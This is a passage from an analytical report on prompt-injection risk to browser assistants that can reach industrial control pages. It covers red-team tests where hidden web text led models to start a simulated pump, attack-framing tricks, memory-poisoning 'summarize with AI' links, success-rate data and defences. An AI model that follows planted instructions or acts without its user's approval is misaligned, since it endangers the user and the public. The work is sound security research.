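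In November, veganmosfet's *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections* tested six models, using a web page instead of the PDF. The agent was a home-made program that ran in a terminal, a text-only command window. It could fetch web pages, read files and use the tools of a new SCADA mock-up, which had a pump, a flow reading, a tank level and an alarm. The agent had no permission checks, so every action was approved in advance. However, the description of the tool for changing values warned the model that the tool controlled real industrial equipment.

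The blogger asked the agent to fetch or summarise a page containing invisible instructions. All six models switched on the pump:

| Model | What it took |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | One simple text |
| Qwen3-coder 30B | The same text |
| gpt-oss-120b | The same text |
| MiniMax M2 | The same text |
| GPT-4o | A new text written for this model |
| GPT-5 | Another new text, with more effort |

GPT-5 tended to refuse changes that nobody had explicitly permitted, so the blogger, veganmosfet, had to disguise the action. When asked afterwards why it had not sought permission, GPT-5 apologised and offered to switch the pump off again. veganmosfet concludes that larger models are harder to fool but can still be fooled, and advises plants to remove the tools that can change values.

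These tests are good evidence that a model can follow instructions in a stranger's text and issue an industrial command despite a warning, but weak evidence of how often this happens, because the blogger doesn't report how many texts failed or how reliably the successful ones worked. The attacker also knew the exact name of the pump's control value. A stranger posting on a public forum wouldn't know this about the waterworks, although an assistant might find the right label on the page.

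More importantly, neither test used a browser assistant. The first used a desktop app and the second a terminal agent. Both had direct SCADA tools, so the model didn't have to open the pump page, find the button and click it. A commercial browser assistant would also have defences that a home-made agent lacks.

GPT-5 was the hardest of the six models to fool, but by December 2026 it is far behind the best. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the tests on newer models. The June 2026 data thefts from BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 show that a newer model can still follow planted instructions. However, copying an address into a form is a less alarming request than starting a pump, and a current model might well be more likely to refuse the second.

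The texts that worked on GPT-4o and GPT-5, like BioShocking and Zenity's attack on WhatsApp, led the model to treat its situation as a game, a demonstration or a test environment. This could be a particular problem in industry, where staff may train on simulators that copy the real control screens. A page full of pumps and valves gives a model little evidence of whether it is looking at a simulator or a real plant.

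### Operating an unfamiliar control screen

A model that obeys a command can still fail if it can't work the controls. In *Beyond touch-based HMI*, Hofmann, Kreitlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could operate a controller when the commands came from an honest operator. They connected five models to a real Siemens S7-1500 PLC and gave each one 50 commands, such as raising the motor speed by 30. Each command required changing between one and four parameters, and they marked it correct only if every parameter ended up with the right value.

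| Model | Correct commands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 96% |
| GPT-5 nano | 96% |
| gpt-oss:20b | 90% |
| Qwen3:32b | 90% |

Most of the errors came from a missing minus sign. For example, GPT-5 increased the motor speed by 10 when told to reduce it by 10. In another case, Qwen3 carried out the same increase twice, so the speed rose by 40 instead of 20. An operator couldn't accept a machine that does the wrong thing once in every 10 or even 50 commands, but an attacker could, because an attacker loses little when an attempt fails and some wrong changes would also cause trouble.

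The models, however, had three ready-made tools, for reading, setting and adjusting values, and a list with the name and address of each of the four parameters, so they didn't have to find their way around a screen. The high scores therefore reflect how well models turn a sentence into a command when they are given the tools and addresses.

If plants adopt this kind of interface, it could also give a hijacked browser assistant an easier route than the pump page. The assistant could type a request to the machine's chatbot, as Atlas did with Rufus. The chatbot would then use its own tools, so a block on the page's buttons wouldn't stop the request.

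More recent evidence suggests that unfamiliar equipment is no longer much of an obstacle to the best models. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports tests by Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that works largely for the government. In the firm's isolated OT laboratory, AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised system at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They adapted when something blocked them and moved physical equipment within minutes.

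These agents were working as attackers from the start, so their success isn't evidence about whether an engineer's assistant would follow a stranger's instructions. Breaking through a network is also a different task from using a web page. But the objection that a model wouldn't know what to do with an unfamiliar control system, which was reasonable in 2025, now looks weak. The remaining difficulty is probably in using the browser. The browser agents that Vardanyan described had trouble with small buttons and with diagrams drawn as a single graphic, and many operator screens have both.

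### The missing test

No published test seems to have put a browser assistant in front of a web control interface, either with an attacker or without one. The evidence comes in pieces:

| Test or incident | What gave the commands | What received them |
|---|---|---|
| Pickren and colleagues | Code planted in a PLC's web page | A real PLC under test |
| Lake Risevatnet | Human intruders | A real valve |
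| Zenity | Hijacked browser assistants | Online accounts and programs on a computer |
| veganmosfet | A hijacked desktop assistant, then a hijacked terminal agent | A simulated pump |
| Hofmann and colleagues | An agent obeying its operator | A real PLC with four parameters |
| Townsend | AI models acting as attackers | Equipment in an isolated laboratory |

Only Zenity's work used browser assistants, and it did not include a controller. Combining the separate results does not prove the full attack, because each link between them adds uncertainty. An assistant that deletes a cloud server might refuse to act on a page headed "High-pressure pump", or it might follow the instruction but click the wrong part of the diagram.

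A direct test wouldn't be difficult. A laboratory could wire an indicator lamp to a spare PLC that has a web server, log in to the PLC's web page with an engineer's account, and plant instructions in a forum post. It could then count how often the lamp came on with each assistant and approval setting. Until someone runs such a test, the full chain is a well-supported inference.

### What the plant does with the command

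If the assistant presses "Stop", the result depends on how the engineers programmed the PLC. In one common arrangement, the PLC stays in automatic mode and restarts the pump when the tank level drops below the set value. In another, the button switches the pump to manual mode, and the pump stays off until a person restarts it.

Suppose the tank holds 600 cubic metres and the town uses 100 cubic metres an hour. With the pump off, a full tank lasts

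*t* = *V* / *Q* = 600 / 100 = 6 hours

A low-level alarm set at 30% would sound after 4.2 hours, leaving the staff 1.8 hours to restart the pump. If nobody acted for four hours, as at Lake Risevatnet, the tank would still be a third full. The best objection to the premise about acceptance is that many processes change slowly, and plants have alarms and staff to deal with a stopped pump because pumps also stop for reasons other than an attack.

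The objection is weaker if the assistant can also change the alarm from the same page. It could lower the alarm limit to 5% before stopping the pump, and the warning would then come after 5.7 hours, with 18 minutes of water left. Even so, an assistant that only clicks buttons can't falsify the readings that operators see, as Pickren and colleagues' malware could, so an operator at another screen would still see the true tank level.

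Interlocks are a stronger barrier because they work even when nobody is watching. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to disable safety systems at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, but they had infiltrated the plant's network and their malware was specialised. A forum post can achieve far less through a pump page. If a plant's safety equipment is separate and in working order, the likely result of a hijacked assistant is an interruption to service. Serious damage would require a missing interlock or a harmful setting that the interlocks still allow.

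The engineer may also notice the assistant opening the pump page and intervene, but this seems less likely given that the user's original task appeared to finish normally in several of Zenity's attacks. The time available to intervene also depends on the equipment. A stopped pump leaves hours to fix the problem, but a valve that closes too fast in a long pipe can send a pressure wave through the water and burst the pipe within seconds.

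## How often attacks succeed and what has been seen in use

A hijacked assistant can only stop the pump if the model obeys the attacker's text. AI companies test how often this happens and report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in which the assistant did what the attacker wanted:

attack success rate = successful attempts / all attempts

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's tests published on 1 September 2026, gives attack success rates for browser use. The test had 110 web environments, each with an attack that professional testers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic made ten attempts in each environment, and a program checked whether the attack had worked. With safeguards off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, or 2.64%. At least one attempt succeeded in 10 of the 110 environments, or 9.1%, which is the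 more relevant rate for an attacker who can keep trying.

Anthropic chose environments in which the model always encounters the attack, so the 2.64% is the chance that the model obeys hostile text it has already read. The chance that an engineer's assistant encounters such text on an ordinary working day is separate and probably much smaller.

### Browser results in 2026

Anthropic also ran the test with auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode scans what the model reads for planted instructions and checks actions before they run.

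| Model | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards off | Environments with a success, safeguards off | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |

The models ran in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product that can use a browser. Cowork always scans for planted instructions, so no Cowork customer has the setup in the "safeguards off" columns. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and rated them all low in severity.

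Fable 5.1 is a more capable model than Sonnet 5 but did worse here, partly because Anthropic's filters send some requests, such as those that look like hacking, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 handled 11% of the attempts, or about 121, and 20 of the 29 successful attacks were among them, a success rate of roughly one in six. Fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded when Fable 5.1 handled the request. An attacker might be able to trigger the switch by filling a page with hacking terms, and a genuine security notice about a PLC might trigger it by accident, but both are guesses.

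Success rates were higher a year earlier. In late 2025 Anthropic tested its browser extension against an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 tries per environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. In July 2026 Anthropic named browser use among the areas where Opus 5 had improved most, and The Decoder reported a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, a result that depended on auto mode. In the September test, 2.09% of attempts worked on Opus 5 without safeguards, which suggests that the July result was due in large part to the safeguards.

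The fall from 1.4% to zero may also overstate the progress, because the September 2026 test reused attacks written for an older model, whereas the 2025 attacker adapted its attacks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. The card also mentions a weakness, which according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) concerns text that users paste in themselves. Engineers often paste text, such as a supplier's email, into the side panel. The email then arrives as part of the engineer's own message, so the model has less reason to treat it as untrusted.

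### Claude compared with other models

Anthropic's browser test covered only Claude, so it gives no rate for Gemini in Chrome, Copilot in Edge or ChatGPT. The same card compares Claude with other companies' models on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security-testing company. It covers coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen, the last of which is closest to using a browser. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that worked on many models, and calculated how likely an attacker was to succeed within a given number of tries.

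| Model | Chance of success within 15 tries |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| Most other companies' models | 24% to 53% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result of any model from outside Anthropic. The gap between it and Fable 5.1 was ninefold, but this doesn't measure Google's browser assistant, which has its own defences. Screen use was also Fable 5.1's weakest area, with attackers having a 4.1% chance of success within 15 tries.

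The Decoder reported in July that Opus 5 had scored 2.0% on an earlier version of this benchmark. By September, Gray Swan had added attacks and scenarios, and the tests now allowed handovers to older models. Opus 5's score more than doubled without a new release of the model.

The scenarios also determine what counts as a successful attack. Gray Swan's scenarios involve harmful actions such as stealing data, destroying it or making payments. If an assistant told the engineer that a pump could take 10 bar when the manual said 6, the benchmark wouldn't count it. The low rates therefore offer little reassurance to a utility that allows only summaries. In the Purdue study of industrial documents, Claude resisted every attempt to override its instructions but often accepted a planted falsehood.

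### Stronger attackers

The attacker's skill can matter more than the choice of model. Gray Swan also makes Shade, a program that learns to write better injections, and Anthropic reports results for two versions of it on the same 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. Each version had 200 tries per scenario.

| Model (with extended reasoning) | Older Shade, scanning off | Newer Shade, scanning off | Newer Shade, scanning on |
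|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, but the newer attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in nine attempts out of ten. All the newer attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came after a handover to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because Shade trained on the same scenarios it was tested on. A real attacker doesn't know the target's exact setup, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. These are fair objections, and the test involved coding rather than browsing. But anyone can subscribe to a commercial assistant and practise on it at home, so the forum post that the engineer's assistant reads may be the attacker's hundredth draft. An attacker can't rehearse on the waterworks' own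 pump page, so practice would help more with getting the model to follow malicious instructions than with finding the right button.

The success rate also depends on the kind of task. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. By September, only 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 had succeeded in Anthropic's test of screen use. The attackers may not have been equally strong, but a change in the test is unlikely to explain all of such a large improvement.

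Attacks can succeed far more often against research agents than against commercial products. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, planted attacks in copies of 1,091 real web pages and gave them to a conventional planner, the part of an agent that reads a page and decides what to do. The planner accepted 73.1% of the attacks. The attacks, software and definition of success differed between this test and Anthropic's, so neither 73.1% nor Anthropic's 2.64% is the true rate for browser assistants in general.

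### Many chances to fail

A low rate per attempt can still produce a high risk over time. Let *p* be the chance that one hostile item succeeds and *k* the number of hostile items the assistant reads. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

Pr(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 1%, the results are:

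| Hostile items read | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |

Only hostile items count as attacks. An engineer's assistant may read a hundred pages a day, but if it encountered one attack a month, it would take more than eight years to reach 100. At a large utility with 100 engineers, one email sent to all of them could produce 100 attacks in a morning.

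The formula assumes that attempts succeed independently, and Anthropic's browser test shows one way this assumption fails. At 2.64% per attempt, the formula predicts that ten attempts will succeed at least once in 23% of environments, or about 26 of the 110, but the actual number was 10. Successes clustered because some attacks worked against the model and most never did, however often Anthropic repeated them. In an extreme case, one attack in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do. The average rate is still 1%, but sending the same attack a hundred times gives only a 1% chance of any success. For the utility with 100 engineers, a mass email would fail completely more often than the formula suggests, but when it worked, it could work on nearly everyone.

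The formula can also underestimate the chance of at least one success. If an attacker learns from each failure, so that the chance of success rises by one percentage point per attempt, from 1% on the first to 10% on the tenth, the chance of at least one success is 43%, compared with 9.6% if the attacker never improves. An attack that changes the assistant's memory or the browser's history, as Zenity's did by planting history entries, has a similar effect because one early success makes later ones easier.

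The same arithmetic applies to the zeros in Anthropic's results. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 1,100 attempts, this chance drops below 5% only when *p* is above about 0.27%. Seeing no successes is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.27%, and at that rate 100 hostile items would have a 24% chance of producing at least one success. Because successes cluster by environment, it may be more realistic to count 110 trials instead of 1,100, which raises the limit to 2.7%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test, not to an attacker who has studied auto mode and adapted to it.

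### Injected text on real websites

The calculation needs a value for *k*, which is much harder to find than a value for *p*. Iqbal notes that injections aimed at AI agents already appear on live websites and that outsiders can add content to web pages in many ways. Advertisers and other third parties supply content to 92% of pages, and half of the top 1,000 sites use content from at least 66 such parties. These numbers show how many parties could plant text, but not how many do. One of Iqbal's examples of attacks "manifesting in practice" is the hidden instructions on Reddit, but this example includes work by Brave, whose attack on Comet was a demonstration by researchers.

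Microsoft researchers found better evidence of actual use when they examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found more than 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, intended to change what an assistant remembers. Many of the links were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary of the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations.

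Every case involved a real business promoting itself, and none involved criminals. One of the businesses sold security products. Free tools generate these links, and their makers advertise the tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory". The practice resembles the tricks companies use to climb in search results, and Microsoft compares it to adware.

Microsoft counted only attempts and doesn't report how many people clicked the links or how many assistants stored the text. It found that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had earlier reported in Copilot. The sample came from links in email, so it provides little evidence about text hidden in web pages, which is the kind of injection that Anthropic tests.

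For the waterworks, the likely result is a biased purchase. A pump distributor's button could make the assistant favour that distributor's seals for months after the engineer has forgotten clicking it. This is a nuisance, but a careful buyer would compare prices anyway. The technique would be more worrying if the distributor's site had a forum. Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a site may also trust comments that strangers post there, so an attacker could post in the forum and exploit the trust created by the distributor's button.

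The evidence of injection in everyday use is strong for marketing and much thinner for theft. Researchers at Brave, LayerX and Zenity all got assistants to hand over private data, but they did so to demonstrate a flaw. Criminals did steal real conversations through fake AI extensions, but those extensions copied the text directly, without injecting anything. The evidence for theft could change quickly, because a link that can carry the instruction "remember this company" can carry a more harmful instruction just as easily.

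### Web and email threats on control-system computers

Data on ordinary malware give a rough idea of how often outside content reaches industrial computers. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q4 2025* (2026) counts the ICS computers on which Kaspersky antivirus software blocked something malicious. The share was 19.7% in the last quarter of 2025. The software blocked threats from the internet on 7.67% of the computers and threats from email on 2.76%. Some computers probably encountered both, so the combined share lies between 7.67% and 10.43%.

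The overall share barely changed in the first quarter of 2026, when it was 19.6%, according to Security MEA's *Kaspersky Reports Rise in Cyberattacks on Manufacturing Sector*. It ranged from 9.1% in Northern Europe to 27.4% in Africa. The article doesn't break the total down by source, so the web and email shares may still have shifted.

These figures are useful mainly as evidence against the claim that control systems are cut off from the outside world. A computer must have some route to the web for software to block a web threat on it, so at least one in thirteen computers in the sample had such a route. The true share is presumably higher, since many connected computers will have met no threat that quarter. Biometric systems, such as fingerprint readers at doors, had the highest overall share of computers with blocked threats in early 2026, at 26.4%. Security MEA explains that these systems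 commonly have internet access and that people use them for email.

In late 2025 attackers emailed recruiters a malicious program disguised as a job applicant's CV. Kaspersky's software blocked the worm it carried on ICS computers in every region of the world, so apparently some computers in industrial systems also receive ordinary office mail. An email with instructions for an AI assistant could reach them the same way.

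Multiplying 7.67% by an attack success rate would give a meaningless number. The sample can't show how many of the computers have a browser assistant, and it includes only those that run Kaspersky's software, which may be better or worse protected than others. None of the report's categories covers prompt injection, and a scanner that looks for harmful code would not normally block instructions written in ordinary English. An assistant is most likely to encounter a pump page on an engineer's office laptop, which may not count as an ICS computer at all.

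The internet figure has fallen to its lowest level since 2022, which Kaspersky explains in two ways. Companies now block more threats before they reach the plant's computers, and attackers have become better at hiding harmful files on legitimate services, where security software has more trouble recognising them. The fall may therefore partly reflect threats that went undetected. Prompt injection on a well-known forum is hard to stop for a similar reason, because a company can't easily block a site that its engineers need.

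### Incidents at plants

This evidence includes no confirmed plant incident that began with a browser assistant. The intruders at Lake Risevatnet and the Mexican water utility did not need an operator's browser assistant.

Plant staff might not recognise such an incident, because a stopped pump would look like the engineer's own mistake. To find the real cause, an investigator would need a record of what the assistant read just before the pump stopped, and the attacker could have edited the forum post before the investigation began.

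Another, less worrying explanation for a lack of cases is that attackers tend to use the easiest method. A control panel with a weak password is easier to exploit than a browser assistant, whose user may never open the page that carries the attack. As long as plants leave such panels on the internet, few attackers have a reason to go through an engineer's browser.

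## Defences in the model and the browser

Browser makers can try to stop an injected instruction by training the model to ignore it, scanning for it with a filter, restricting which sites and actions the assistant can use, or making the user confirm the action. Google's design for Chrome uses all four methods.

One case is enough to compare the defences. The waterworks engineer is at the office and has the PLC's own web page open at `http://192.168.10.20`, a numeric address that works only inside the utility's network. The page has a "Start" button for a pump that is off because its inlet valve is closed for repairs. In another tab, a stranger's forum post contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to press "Start".

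### Training against attacks

In adversarial training, developers collect attacks that fool a model and train the model on them until it keeps to the user's task. They find new attacks through red teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company automated this process for its Atlas browser. An attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns the agent's actions and reasoning. The attacking model uses this feedback to revise the draft several times before settling on a final version. It learns through reinforcement learning, so methods that succeed become more likely in later attempts. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that worked, and by late December 2025 it had given all Atlas users a model trained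 this way.

The attacking model has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show users. It found attacks that unfolded over tens or hundreds of steps, some using methods that OpenAI's human testers had missed. In one, a planted email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter.

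OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update, so it's hard to tell how much the training helped. The company calls prompt injection a long-term challenge and compares it to online scams, which are also "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A model trained against one attacker may still fail against a better one, as Opus 5 did when Gray Swan improved its attack program. The same problem presumably applies to OpenAI's Chrome extension.

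Training has a great advantage for the pump because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the page. A model that ignores the forum post won't press "Start", whatever the button does. But resistance may be weaker in settings that were rare in training. OpenAI's examples of harmful tasks are sending emails and making bank transactions. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) writes that Google's automated tests prioritise attacks that could do lasting harm, such as those that make payments or leak credentials. Neither company mentions industrial controls.

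Training an assistant to treat text in documents as untrusted can also make it less useful. Engineers sometimes want it to follow instructions in a document, such as a supplier's start-up procedure, and it might refuse. OpenAI doesn't report how often this happens.

### Filters and a second model

A filter is a separate program, often another AI model, that looks for injected instructions in what the assistant reads. While the main model plans its next step, Chrome's filter checks every page the assistant sees. If the filter classifies a page as a deliberate attempt to misdirect the model, Chrome blocks actions based on that page. Parker, who works on Chrome's security team, says the filter can't catch every attack.

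Like training, a filter can protect the pump without any information about pumps, because it only has to recognise the forum post as an attack. The drawback is false alarms, which the best of the detectors that Wang and colleagues tested also raised. Technical documents could be especially likely to trigger them, since genuine manuals are full of commands to open valves and press buttons.

Google also has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, check whether the main model's proposed action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only a description of the action, not the web page, so hidden text on the page can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the main model has to plan again, and after repeated failures the main model can hand control back to the user. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before actions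 that the company has added to its newer "dots", which are agents that run all the time.

Whether such a check would save the pump probably depends on what the engineer had asked for. If the request was to summarise the forum thread, pressing "Start" is unrelated to it, and the critic should veto the click. If the request was to help get the pump running again, the click looks like the obvious next step. The critic has no information about the closed valve, and the main model may not have any either. A critic of this kind is therefore best at stopping actions unrelated to the request, and a careful attacker would get around it by writing a post for people who are already trying to fix that model of pump.

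Google measures attack success rates to judge changes to these layers, but it published none with the design.

### Limits enforced by ordinary code

Vardanyan argues against relying on any model's judgement for safety. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training and filters make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule out any type of attack.
2. A browser assistant has all its user's privileges, across email, banking and company systems.
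3. With privileges like these, even a 1% failure rate is unacceptable.
4. The limits on what an assistant can do should therefore be in ordinary code, which no text on a page can persuade.

Vardanyan concludes that developers should build specialised tools with narrow powers instead of assistants that can do anything on the web.

One objection to rigid limits is that they block useful work. An engineer researching a fault needs forums and supplier sites that nobody could have listed in advance. Google's developers ran into a small version of this problem with Chrome's assistant. It isn't supposed to act on pages loaded over http, which is unencrypted, but many sites have old http links that switch to the encrypted version, https, when opened. A comment in Chromium's code explains that rejecting these links too early "would be too serious of an impediment", so the check can let them through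 at first.

The third premise is also too strong as a general rule, because people accept some risk of error from human colleagues and from an assistant that books a restaurant. The premise is much more convincing when the assistant is operating a pump. The engineer loses very little by pressing "Start" in person, so the reply about useful work is much weaker for control pages than for forums.

Google's design includes several fixed limits. For each task, Chrome keeps a set of websites that the assistant may read and a set on which it may also click and type. A gating function that never sees untrusted page content decides which sites are relevant. This decision still relies on a model's judgement, but the browser enforces it. Ordinary code also checks web addresses that the model generates and allows only known public ones. The assistant therefore shouldn't be able to open the pump page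 by typing in its private address, although in this case the page is already open.

Parker writes that Google began with a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the assistant could act, and planned to adjust the rules to reduce "unnecessary friction". Berschadski again described the limit to relevant sites as one of the design's main protections in *Future Mode Part 2* (August 2026).

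### What Chrome does with a numeric address

Neither description mentions numeric addresses, but the code does. A function in Chromium decides whether the assistant may act on a page. In the version from August 2025, Chromium's *site_policy.cc* (2025) makes these checks in order:

1. Accept the page if it is blank or at localhost, the computer's own address.
2. Reject it if its address doesn't start with https or is numeric.
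3. Reject it if Safe Browsing, Chrome's protection against dangerous sites, is off.
4. Reject it if its address imitates that of another site.
5. Look it up in a blocklist, and reject it if no list is available.

(An optional list of approved sites can settle the matter after the third check.)

The pump page at `http://192.168.10.20` fails the second check both because it uses http and because it has a numeric address. Chrome's assistant would not press "Start" there, even if the forum post persuaded it to or the engineer asked it to. A copy of the code from January 2026 lists a numeric address as a separate reason for refusal, so Chromium seems to have kept the rule at least until then, though Google may have changed it since.

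This is the clearest protection that any of the four defences gives the pump, but it is partly luck, because the rule checks how the address is written rather than what the page controls. If the utility gave the PLC a name and an encrypted connection, which is normally good security practice, the page's address would become `https://pump3.waterworks.example` and pass the second check. The page would also pass if the engineer opened it from home through the remote-access portal, because the browser would show the portal's address. In either case, the fixed checks would stop the assistant only if the page were on the blocklist, and Google is unlikely to know that the page exists.

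Some remote-access programs also make a distant machine's page appear at localhost, and the 2025 code accepted localhost without further checks. The weak localhost block that Zenity found in Gemini was probably added later.

The rule governs only actions by Chrome's own assistant. Extensions from other companies, such as ChatGPT's or Claude's, have their own rules. The Chrome rule also wouldn't necessarily stop the engineer from sharing the page with Gemini and getting a false answer about it.

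Code can also have mistakes. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* reported a flaw, since patched, that let crafted content get around Lockdown Mode's restrictions. Unlike a failure of judgement, this kind of flaw comes from a faulty line that a programmer can find and correct.

### Restricting each element to what it can do

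Limits on whole sites are crude, because a single page can mix harmless text, advertisements and buttons that trigger important actions. Iqbal, of Washington University in St. Louis, designed INTACT, a system that sets limits for each element of a page, such as a paragraph, link or button. Browsers already treat these elements differently. For example, a link can open another page but a paragraph can't. An assistant that receives the whole page as text loses this protection, so a sentence in a paragraph can lead it to press a button elsewhere.

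INTACT works in four steps:

1. As the page loads, it records whose script created or changed each element.
2. It labels each element with the actions it supports, such as clicking or typing.
3. It shows the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a log of the actions chosen so far. The model decides whether the task needs that element, without seeing the text of any other.
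4. Ordinary code carries out the plan. It rejects any action that the element doesn't support, and asks the user before acting on content from a third party, meaning anyone other than the site's owner.

The record of who wrote what proved important because when an advertiser's script adds a button to a shop's page, the browser treats the button as the shop's own. On 1,270 real pages, this hid the origin of 58.7% of third-party elements. Iqbal points out that Chrome's assistant has the same weakness, because it hides frames that come from unrelated sites but not content that an outside script has written into the main page.

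Iqbal tested INTACT on the same 1,091 attacked pages as the conventional planner. Half contained a note with an instruction to click on something elsewhere on the page, and the other half contained a planted text box with an instruction to type data from the page into it. The model was told to follow any instruction it read, so the test shows what happens once training has failed completely.

| | Conventional planner | INTACT |
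|---|---|---|
| Attacks that got into the plan | 73.1% | 12.8% |
| Attacks that copied page data (of 546) | 345 | 0 |
| Plans judged unsuitable for a harmless task | 4.9% | 10% |
| Typical planning time | 2.5 seconds | 83.2 seconds |
| Typical cost per task | $0.0021 | $0.0045 |

None of the 12.8% would have gone ahead without the user's consent. In most of these cases the model tried to click a planted "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form, and a user might well approve that.

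Iqbal puts the loss of usefulness at 3.7%, the share of harmless tasks for which an AI judge found only the conventional plan suitable. This is probably too low, because the judge often couldn't decide. Among the 611 tasks where it reached a verdict on both plans, the share was 6.5%. Neither planner carried out its plans, so the test doesn't show how many tasks would have succeeded. INTACT also can't compare values in different elements, so the engineer couldn't ask it to open the hottest pump's page. The delay may be easier to fix. Iqbal estimates that running the model's calls in parallel would cut planning to 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built this.

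At the waterworks, INTACT would have the model decide whether to click "Start" without the forum post in its input, so the post shouldn't be able to cause the click. This is a better kind of protection than Chrome's address rule because it works at any address. However, it is untested for this case, since Iqbal considered only attacks within a single page.

However, the consent step wouldn't prevent a click that the model chose for some other reason, such as misinterpreting the engineer's request. The button belongs to the pump page's owner, so INTACT would press it without requesting consent. SOPGuard wouldn't catch the click either. INTACT also trusts whatever a site's own server delivers, including a stranger's post on a forum.

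### Whether starting a pump needs approval

User confirmation is the last defence before the click. It can stop an attack that has got past every other defence, and it also catches mistakes the assistant makes when there is no attack. It works only if the assistant recognises that an action is important enough to ask about.

Google's rules mostly cover money, messages, personal data and passwords. The table applies them to the pump page opened through the portal, where the numeric-address rule doesn't help. The triggers come from Parker, Berschadski and Google's help page for auto browse.

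| When Chrome asks or hands over | Would pressing "Start" count? |
|---|---|
| Opening a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks | Very unlikely |
| Signing in with the password manager | Only if the engineer isn't logged in yet |
| Payments and contracts | No |
| Sending messages | No |
| Submitting a web form | Only if the page's maker built the button as a form |
| Modifying the user's data | Perhaps for a pressure setting, less clearly for a motor |
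| Other consequential actions | Yes, if the model understands what the button does |

The documentation therefore doesn't settle the question. Two identical-looking pump pages could get different treatment if one sends its command as a form and the other uses a script. Only the last row clearly fits, and it depends on a model's judgement. A current model would probably classify starting a pump as consequential if the page says "High-pressure pump 3", but it might not if the button is just a green triangle, as on a music player. Parker promises only that the assistant "will try to pause" before such actions.

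OpenAI gives purchases and emails as its examples of actions that need confirmation in Atlas, so it leaves the same doubt.

### Approval fatigue

A confirmation also fails if the user approves it without reading it. People who see many requests, nearly all of them harmless, tend to stop paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Both companies rely heavily on users staying attentive. Google tells users that monitoring their tasks is the most important way to protect themselves, and OpenAI advises them to take a moment to check each request. Neither gives figures on how many people follow this advice.

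The other evidence is indirect. The engineer who clicked "always accept" in veganmosfet's test was a character in a scenario, and Zenity's victim who approved access to Google Drive was part of a demonstration. These examples show how a confirmation can fail, but not how often. The earlier research on warnings that Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite gives some reason for pessimism. Plant staff read alarms as part of their work, which may make them more careful than most people or more used to dismissing warnings.

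Iqbal's results show how many requests different rules would produce. An assistant that asks only about third-party content would interrupt 112 of the 1,091 harmless tasks. In 58 of those 112, the request concerned a cookie banner or similar consent notice, which most people dismiss without thinking, so keeping requests this infrequent may not keep users alert.

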